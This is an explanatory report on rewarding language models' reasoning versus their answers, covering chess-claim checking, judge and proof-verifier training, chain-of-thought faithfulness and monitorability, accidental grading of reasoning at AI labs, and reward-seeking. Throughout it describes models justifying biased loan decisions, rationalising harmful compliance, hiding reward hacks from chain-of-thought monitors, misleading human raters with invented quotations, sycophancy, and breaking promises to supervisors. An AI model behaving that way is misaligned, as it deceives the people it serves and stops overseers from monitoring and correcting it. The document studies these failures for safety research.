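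Formal proof is much stricter. Mathematicians can write a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with some Lean code, and the three papers since retracted over a sign error had none.

A Lean check covers only the statement in the code. According to a passage theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, the code proves a corollary from the paper instead. The checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, although Lean's list of the proof's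 assumptions showed that the proof relied on something extra. Lean also checks only the finished proof, not the reasoning that led to it, and it can't check a diagnosis at all.

### Checkable claims about chess

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues avoided unreliable graders by rewarding only claims that a program can check. The program must be able to find each claim in the text and have a correct answer to compare it with. They first trained models to imitate 10,000 artificial analyses of chess positions, all in the same format. Each analysis considers three moves, states whether each one captures a piece or gives check, estimates the chance of winning, and predicts how play would continue. Simple text matching can find these claims. The program can then check some of them against the rules of chess and the rest against the chess engine Stockfish.

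Reinforcement learning then used the reward

reward = format + quality of the chosen move + (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₇*r*₇).

Each *r* is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, and the weights add up to 1. If the model puts the chance of winning at 84% and Stockfish puts it at 87%, the claim scores about 0.71, and an error of ten percentage points or more scores zero. One of the seven scores depends on whether the model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest. The weights shift towards whatever the model does worst. The model soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight on that score fell from 1/7 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps.

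The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Move fits the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome and process reward | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

The process reward made the reasoning much sounder without making the model noticeably better at finding the best move. A very small model trained on school arithmetic showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 76.0% with the outcome reward alone and 76.3% with both rewards, but the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. Its answers also agreed with its reasoning 88.9% of the time, up from 62.1%.

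These figures probably exaggerate the harm that outcome rewards do. Kim and colleagues count a missing estimate of the chance of winning as an error of 100 points. With outcome rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average error of 100 points, so it had almost certainly stopped giving estimates. That makes its reasoning less informative, but not necessarily false. The comparison also favored the process reward, because it rewarded the same things the researchers later measured.

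Three language models acting as judges also rated the process-trained reasoning higher, at 3.42 out of 5 against 2.58 at equal accuracy. But the comparison model had never learned the format, and the judges' instructions favoured concrete details, such as chances of winning, which the format supplies.

In a stronger test, the researchers edited the written analysis and checked whether the model changed its move. When the edit gave a different move the best chance of winning, the process-trained model changed its choice 94% of the time, compared with 42% for the outcome-trained model. The process reward therefore seems to have made the model's choice depend more on the written reasoning, as well as making that reasoning more accurate.

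### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

For tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing, developers often train one model to judge another's work. The judge reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the better response. With only two options, it can easily be right by luck. Suppose it writes a sound critique 40 times out of 100 and always picks the right response when it does. If it guesses the other 60 times, it gets about 30 of those right too, so about 30 of its 70 correct verdicts follow unsound critiques. An outcome reward gives all 70 the same score. If the task were instead to calculate a number, and the 60 unsound attempts reached the right one only 2% of the time, about 3% of the correct answers would come from unsound reasoning.

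Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques with 26% of its correct verdicts, and a model with 7 billion parameters did so with 44%. But on competition mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

This may help explain why researchers disagree about outcome rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding answers encourages correct reasoning, which is plausible where unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. But *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* reports high rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers even in school arithmetic, so whether this is rare depends a lot on how strictly one grades the reasoning.

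Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), another team at Alibaba, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the experts' explanations into separate points and counted how many a judge also made. In one example, the two responses were ads for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never mentioned the name. OpenAI's o3 gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini picked the same response, but it praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of the ads.

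The researchers then trained judges with a reward that multiplies the two things they wanted:

reward = agreement with the experts' reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

Judges made 25% of the experts' points before training, 21% after training on verdicts alone, and 37% after training with the combined reward. One-sided praise made up 18% of their reasons before training, 62% after training on verdicts alone, and almost none with the combined reward. The combined reward also led to higher accuracy, with the larger of two models averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when only verdicts were rewarded. This differs from the chess result, perhaps because rewarding only verdicts so often rewards lucky guesses when there are just two options.

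Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of soundness, because a judge gets no credit for spotting a real flaw the experts missed. On creative writing, which the judges had not trained on, the combined reward raised agreement only from 24% to 25%, although the outcome reward lowered it to 17%. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its real goals, which nothing in their experiments suggests.

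### Why the verdict has to be right

In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues also rewarded judges for matching human critiques, but a wrong verdict earned nothing, however good the critique looked. A right verdict earned 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique made mostly the same main points as a human's. The table compares this reward with others, using a bonus of 1 point and treating each critique as either matching or not.

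| Judge's attempt | Verdict only | Bonus always | Bonus only if right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching critique | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right verdict, poor critique | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, matching critique | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, poor critique | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the judge can always earn the bonus, a wrong verdict with a human-like critique is worth as much as a right verdict. In the researchers' data, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so a match there is probably the grader's mistake. Rewarding it would teach the judge to sound like a human critic whatever its verdict. The product also prevents this, but it gives nothing for a right verdict with poor reasons, so the judge learns nothing from getting the verdict right on a hard comparison where no attempt makes any of the experts' points.

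The condition raised accuracy only slightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% on seven benchmarks for their full method, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%. The average was 62.8% without the condition and 61.6% without any reward for critiques. The critiques are better evidence that the condition helps, because without it their similarity to human critiques stopped improving or fell late in training.

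The chess reward worked without such a condition. A program checked those claims against the truth rather than against something a person had written, so a high score was much less likely to be a mistake.

### Teaching a model to assess its own proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, so a model can't learn to write one from an outcome reward. DeepSeek had given up on process reward models when it built R1, but in November 2025 it returned to grading the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it fails. The verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to an expert's.

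This left the same loophole as rewarding judges for their verdicts, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a 0 while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the ratings came from the meta-verifier, part of the rise may only mean that the verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

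Then they trained a prover, which has to write a proof and an assessment of it. Without special training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment.

The accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the score the prover gives itself and the score the verifier gives it. The table shows the most the prover can earn.

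| Verifier's score | Prover's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always earns the prover a higher reward than denying it, and fixing the fault earns more still. The prover therefore does best by looking for objections to its proof and dealing with them before it submits, which is close to what Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

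As the prover improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported, which is easier than finding them. Each proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If no faults were confirmed, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

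The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. Human experts assessed the proofs. But the model also used a great deal of computing to solve the problems, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a prover trained without the reward for self-assessment, so it is hard to tell how much that reward contributed.

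A year later, the frontier has moved beyond contest problems. OpenAI's October release dealt with research questions, and *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026) says that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally." This progress doesn't show how much rewarding the reasoning helps, because developers have also improved many other things about their models.

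### What the successful rewards have in common

Three of these projects also tried a version that worked less well, and the differences suggest what a process reward needs.

For rewards to make reasoning sounder, the grader needs to be able to check the claims in it. Kim and colleagues trained another chess model on quality ratings from GPT-4o-mini. It picked up a habit of thinking out loud, and GPT-4o rated its reasoning at 2.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for the model trained on checked claims and 2.71 for the model trained on outcomes alone. Rewarding reasoning that impressed a judge may therefore have been worse than not rewarding reasoning at all.

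The reward also needs to depend partly on results. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded judges only for their reasons, the judges gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

If the grader is a trained model, someone has to keep correcting it. Human critiques covered only part of the data in the January study, so the researchers trained a grader to predict how well a critique would match a human's. Without further training, this grader became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. When the researchers kept retraining it on new critiques, it stayed accurate, and the judge did about as well as one trained on human critiques throughout. Stockfish didn't need retraining, because its evaluation of a position doesn't depend on how a model writes about it.

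The link between rewards and results can be indirect. DeepSeek's prover had no answer key, so a verifier trained on experts' marks scored its proofs instead. But mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof works, and another reader can confirm a fault in it. Experts on long-range forecasts agree much less about which arguments are good, so a verifier trained on their marks would be a weaker substitute for results.

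## When training produces justification instead of deliberation

A chain of thought may contain no errors and still have played no part in producing the answer. *Do models say what they learn?*, a report on unfinished research, describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with reinforcement learning to decide on loan applications with a bias, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by whichever attribute earned the reward, such as nationality, but its reasoning rarely mentioned that attribute as a factor. If such a model approves a Canadian and writes that she has a steady income, the statement may be true, but she would have got the loan without one.

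### A definition without motives

Cases like this suggest a definition of justification that depends only on behaviour. A model is justifying rather than deliberating if a factor its text doesn't mention determines the answer, and the text gives other reasons for that answer. Researchers can test for this by changing the factor to see whether the answer changes, and by cutting or altering the text to see whether the answer stays the same.

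The definition doesn't assume that the model wants anything. Defensive bolstering in people seems to involve pride, but we can find out that a language model approves loans by nationality without deciding whether it has anything like pride. Assuming human motives could also lead to bad predictions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of human political reasoning on language models, and models without an assigned personality did not appear to slant their reasoning as people do.

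### Opposing instructions

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to have a tendency and then told them to do the opposite. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to recommend the safer or the riskier of two options, or to recommend an immediate payoff or a larger one later.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and training made responses like the best one more likely and responses like the worst one less likely. In the four settings with two options, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it didn't. There was also a penalty for the wrong format, but no reward for the quality of the reasoning.

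After each of ten rounds of training, the researchers gave each model new prompts and a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed what it had learned. The model trained to comply with harmful requests, for instance, had to consider the user's intent and the possible risks. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and less. They still discussed them, but increasingly twisted them to support the trained answer. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help the fight against racism. In another case, the model was supposed to favor the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate payoff and played down the larger one, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

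So a reward for answers alone can produce justification. Training had made one answer very likely, while the instructions called for a discussion of certain principles. Language models tend to write coherent text, which may have led the model to argue that the principles supported the trained answer.

The main version of the experiment made justification easier, because the prompt asked the model what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles. In a stricter version, the prompt told the model to follow the principles. The model obeyed more often, but in most settings it still obeyed less as training continued.

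The training was also unrealistic, as Howe and Carroll acknowledge. Every example rewarded behaviour that the later instructions opposed, and they doubt that a leading developer would train a model that way. They don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples rewarded such behaviour. They also ran each experiment only once.

### Whether other models notice

To measure the change in reasoning, Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They had first tried two other models, which refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the chains, and the two ratings were the same for 27 and within one point for 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to "genuine" and "motivated", Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1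 is perfect agreement.

That is good agreement, but it doesn't fully show that the judge was rating the reasoning. The share of "fully genuine" ratings fell almost in step with the share of responses that followed the principles. A judge or researcher who marked reasoning down whenever it led to a forbidden answer would have produced much the same pattern.

The smaller Llama 3 8B did badly as a judge, and the researchers disagreed with many of its verdicts. They then used it for an easier task, monitoring whether a response follows the spirit of the principles. They looked for violations that the monitor caught when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. These became more common during training in every setting. With Gemini as the monitor, there were never more than two such cases among about 60 test prompts.

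This doesn't show that monitors should ignore the reasoning, because Howe and Carroll counted the cases where reading it misled the monitor but not those where it helped. The models also broke the principles more often as training went on, so there were more violations for the monitor to miss. The number of misleading cases could have risen even if the reasoning had become no more persuasive.

The gap between the two monitors matters in practice because developers often use small monitors to save time and money. Having the small monitor refer doubtful cases to a larger one doesn't help when the small monitor has accepted the reasoning, because it won't flag the case as doubtful.

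Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought might accurately record how the model reached its answer even though that process was slanted. The behavioural definition also covers this case if the chain of thought leaves out the trained tendency. Most researchers, however, have measured faithfulness.

### Counting unmentioned hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark suggesting that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model answers differently with the hint than without it, the hint presumably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

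*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

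Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

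Models were least likely to disclose hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints about what the user believed (53.9%). Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers users see. So someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn of the hint, even when the chain of thought discusses it. The 87.5% may be too high, because a keyword search also counts cases where the model mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

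All of these rates depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's beliefs, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.06. The difference between 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model may therefore partly reflect different questions and graders.

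How faithful a model appears also depends on the kind of hint researchers add to the question. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### What rewarding answers does to faithfulness

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards make reasoning more or less faithful. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that faithfulness in Chen and colleagues' study improved at first, then levelled off well short of complete. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful change.

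Part of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means. *FaithRL* had a language model compare each sentence of a solution with a worked solution, which measures whether the steps are right more than whether they produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning and answer stay consistent when researchers interfere with the reasoning. One common failure is a silent correction. In the café problem, a model might write that 5 × 12 is 62, carry on as if it had written 60, and correctly answer 34. *RFEval* warns that rewarding correct answers can produce accurate models whose reasoning is only a "shell".

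*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* offers a more direct test, and a possible explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers cut a chain of thought off after each token and made the model answer at once. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of its eventual answer after *k* tokens, and *p*ₜ the probability after the whole chain of *T* tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

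CIR = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Suppose a chain has 100 tokens and the model ends up 95% likely to give its answer. If the probability was 25% for the first 80 tokens and 95% from then on, each of the first 80 contributes about 0.42, using logarithms to base 2, and the CIR is about 0.34. If the probability was 95% from the first token, the CIR is zero, and the rest of the chain made no difference.

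The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. The researchers also removed the answer from each chain of reasoning and had a stronger model guess it, with and without seeing the question. If the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should improve the guesses only slightly. By this measure, the chains became less complete on 17 kinds of puzzle. On matrix manipulation, for example, the model's accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

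Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles that ended with low scores on both measures, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. So outcome rewards may make reasoning matter only where a model needs written reasoning to find the answer. The loan decisions and Howe and Carroll's choices between two options don't seem to require it, and many multiple-choice questions probably don't either. If so, models look worst on tests where they have little need for written reasoning.

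A low CIR doesn't by itself show that a model is justifying. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can correctly explain why without working it out again, though her explanation is poor evidence of how she got the answer.

### Training on human approval

Before rewards for checkable answers became common, developers mostly trained chat models on human approval. They had people rate responses, trained a second model to predict the ratings, and rewarded the chat model for responses with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model more correct or just more convincing.

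In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people approved of its answers more often. After training with a grader built for this task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before. After training with a general-purpose grader, they accepted 70.2%, up from 46.7%. The models had learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up. On a programming task, the share of wrong programs that people approved rose by about 18 percentage points.

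A later reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code. The grader never saw the story, so it could judge only how an argument sounded. The model usually saw only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the reanalysts reran the original set-up with the general-purpose grader, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It then argued for that letter, sometimes with invented quotations, which is almost a pure case of justification.

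The reanalysts then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the grader the full story. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Without the full story, even the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from providing the full story.

The reanalysts tested only one of the three original settings and did not repeat the human study, so people might still find the corrected model's wrong answers too convincing. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But the 2024 figures are now weak evidence about ordinary training on human ratings. They are better evidence of what happens when a grader cannot check the answer. That situation may become more common as models take on work that few people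 can judge.

### Whether to reward the chain of thought

OpenAI found that penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought can teach it to stop stating its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Many researchers therefore want to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that reasoning in human language has a safety benefit, because people can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This catches only some misbehaviour, but other ways of overseeing AI are also imperfect. The paper warns that the opportunity may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A chain of thought can be useful for this without being completely faithful. For example, a model that never mentions the user's opinion may still write down that it plans to cheat. *Monitoring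 Monitorability* argues that the important property is monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that graders also give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations. According to the survey, models trained on outcomes mention hints more often than models trained by graders that evaluate the reasoning, but it warns that mentioning hints is a narrow test of faithfulness.

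Other researchers want to reward reasoning when a program or another reliable source can check the steps, as in the chess experiment. Howe and Carroll's models learned to justify themselves without any reward for reasoning, so leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee honesty. Some of the damage also seems easy to repair. When the puzzle researchers added rewards for causal importance and for reasoning from which another model could recover the answer, both measures improved and accuracy stayed as high as with outcome rewards alone. Training the model briefly on good examples before reinforcement learning also helped. In *FaithRL*, rewarding individual steps steadily increased the share of faithful ones.

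Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take a middle position. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information, which is roughly how much easier the output is to predict after reading the reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks well behaved, so it doesn't directly reward a model for hiding bad intentions. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem.

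However, reasoning that predicts a model's answer may not reveal what caused it. If the biased loan model always praises an applicant's income before approving her, a reader can predict the approval perfectly without learning that nationality decided it. Bakker and Anwar's reward would probably do more to help readers predict what a model will do than to help them understand why.

The two sides want partly different things from the text. Someone checking a proof needs each step to be right, and rewarding correct steps helps. Someone trying to find out whether a model is planning to cheat needs text that the model was not trained to improve. A program can verify that a chess move gives check, but there is no comparable way to verify a model's intentions.

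Developers could reward reasoning only on chess and arithmetic, but the same model also handles other tasks. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that even training a model's outputs can change how it writes its reasoning. Developers who try this would have to check whether habits learned on the graded tasks spread to the others.

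### What developers say they do

In 2026, OpenAI said it had accidentally broken its policy against directly grading chains of thought when training reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an automated check found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

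Redwood Research, a safety research group that saw an early draft, mostly agreed. The graders' scores hadn't noticeably changed when they could see the reasoning, and the models did about as well on a test of monitorability as before. Redwood judged that these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is rare events. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that in one in a thousand of these, the model mentioned wanting power for itself, and the grader marked it down. Those 15 attempts in a million would be too few to show up in the average scores, but leading developers use so much reinforcement learning that they might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. Redwood gives this sort of suppression a probability of about 3%. In several OpenAI experiments,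 grading the reasoning didn't change it much, even though the grading in all but one of them affected more attempts than it had in any of the released models. However, those experiments looked at other features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during Claude Mythos's training. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

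The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended on the model's reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% rarer. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a comparable run in which the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

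Not every developer keeps reasoning out of the reward. DeepSeek used a safety grader that read R1's chain of thought. Even developers who follow the practice strictly may find the reasoning less useful over time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Models that predict ordinary text better before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover,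 December 2026) proposes in response that every leading developer publish how long a task its models can complete without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI has already done.

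## Which human findings carry over to language models

Training on a grader's scores resembles accountability in some ways and not in others. The argument for carrying human findings over to models needs six premises, and each could fail on its own:

1. How people reason depends on what they expect a judge to reward, whether they know the judge's views, and whether they have already taken a position.
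2. Training on a grader's scores does for a model what expecting a judge does for a person.
3. A grader can be a known or an unknown audience, depending on how developers use it.
4. A model can settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning, much as a person can take a stand before thinking it through.
5. Models can learn from results that depend partly on luck, as people can.
6. Other things that drive accountable people, such as stress and concern for their reputation, either have a counterpart in training or don't matter much.

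If all six hold, a developer could look up the human experiment whose conditions match her training run and expect a similar result.

The first premise, that the finding holds for people, is true of some findings but not others. People wrote more complex thoughts when they expected to face a stranger, but two attempts to repeat the 1992 result on failing investments did not reproduce it. A finding has to hold for people before it makes sense to ask whether it carries over to models. The other five premises are about models.

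### Selection without expectation

A person who expects to be questioned can immediately change how she thinks, whereas training only selects among finished attempts. Over enough problems, selection could produce some of the same habits, such as checking for objections, even if the model has no representation of a judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can keep earning high reward without any internal concept of reward.

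Some models seem to acquire one anyway. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in how often they broke it should come from the documents.

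The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. As training went on, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on coding style over those of users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, its behaviour changed much less during training.

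So selection can produce something that works like expectation. But the documents told the model what the grader rewarded, so the promise experiment shows only that the late version acts on such information, not that it had worked it out during training. It does sometimes seem to try to work this out. On tasks designed to bring this out, the o3 versions wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts.

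Reinforcement learning also seems to affect behaviour on tasks that weren't part of the training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models exploit loopholes more often on all but one of the paper's tests. The rate rose by an average of 43% on non-coding tasks and roughly quadrupled on coding tasks.

### Telling a model that it will be judged

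The closest equivalent to a psychology experiment on accountability is telling a trained model that someone will judge its work. This changes the model's instructions but not its learned behavior, so the results are poor evidence of how a reward would affect a model during training.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. Every model moved towards the opinion, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between prompts where the user added "I will be evaluating your response" and prompts where the user added "I always trust AI expertise". But wording a wrong opinion as something "we think" lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%.

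The models seem to use the acceptability heuristic even without accountability. In Tetlock's theory, people adopt an audience's view because they will have to answer to that audience, but the models adopted the user's view about as readily when the user promised to trust them. However, the questions required only a word or a phrase as an answer and no multi-step reasoning, so expecting an evaluation could have improved little.

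Threats and bribes don't reliably help on harder questions either. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried eight of them on five models, including a $1,000 tip and a threat to report the model to HR. They found no meaningful overall effect across 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. A prompt could raise accuracy on a single question by as much as 36 percentage points or lower it by as much as 35, and nobody could predict which. All five models are now much less capable than the best current ones.

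Prompts have clearer effects on style. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a prompt that encouraged caution made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hedge more and give fewer confident wrong answers. Accuracy also rose modestly when the model reasoned at length. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that agents used a more varied vocabulary when told researchers were evaluating them, while a passive audience only made their messages longer.

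In another test of wording, *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) had six AI agents handle an order in turn, from raw materials to the shop, and report anything suspicious. Some prompts made each agent individually responsible for raising the alarm, and others made the agents jointly responsible. People are often slower to act when others share the responsibility, so Arslan predicted that shared responsibility would make the agents worse at reporting faults, especially when more companies were involved. The predicted pattern didn't appear in 345,600 requests to each of two models.

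Being judged may still affect how models behave, despite these null results. A capable model may treat a remark about evaluation as a sign that it is being tested, and then do whatever the testers seem to want. Højmark and colleagues put their information into training documents partly for this reason. A model that has gone through millions of graded attempts may also already behave as if it were being graded, so telling it once more would change little.

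### Known graders and changing graders

At the start of training, a model's reasoning doesn't reflect its grader's preferences, but it gradually comes to if the same grader scores every attempt. A fixed grader in effect becomes a known audience, and the human findings predict that the model will conform to it. The model will also conform to the grader's mistakes, like the engineer who reports what her boss believes. The model that learned to answer mathematics problems with "Happy Birthday" is an extreme case.

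Varying the grader from problem to problem might restore some of the uncertainty. Suppose five graders all give 0.3 for catching a real mistake, one of them also gives 0.5 for a favourite phrase, and a solution has room for only one of the two. If that grader scores everything, training favours the phrase. If the program picks one of the five at random for each problem, the phrase earns only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 on average, and training favours catching the mistake, which still earns 0.3.

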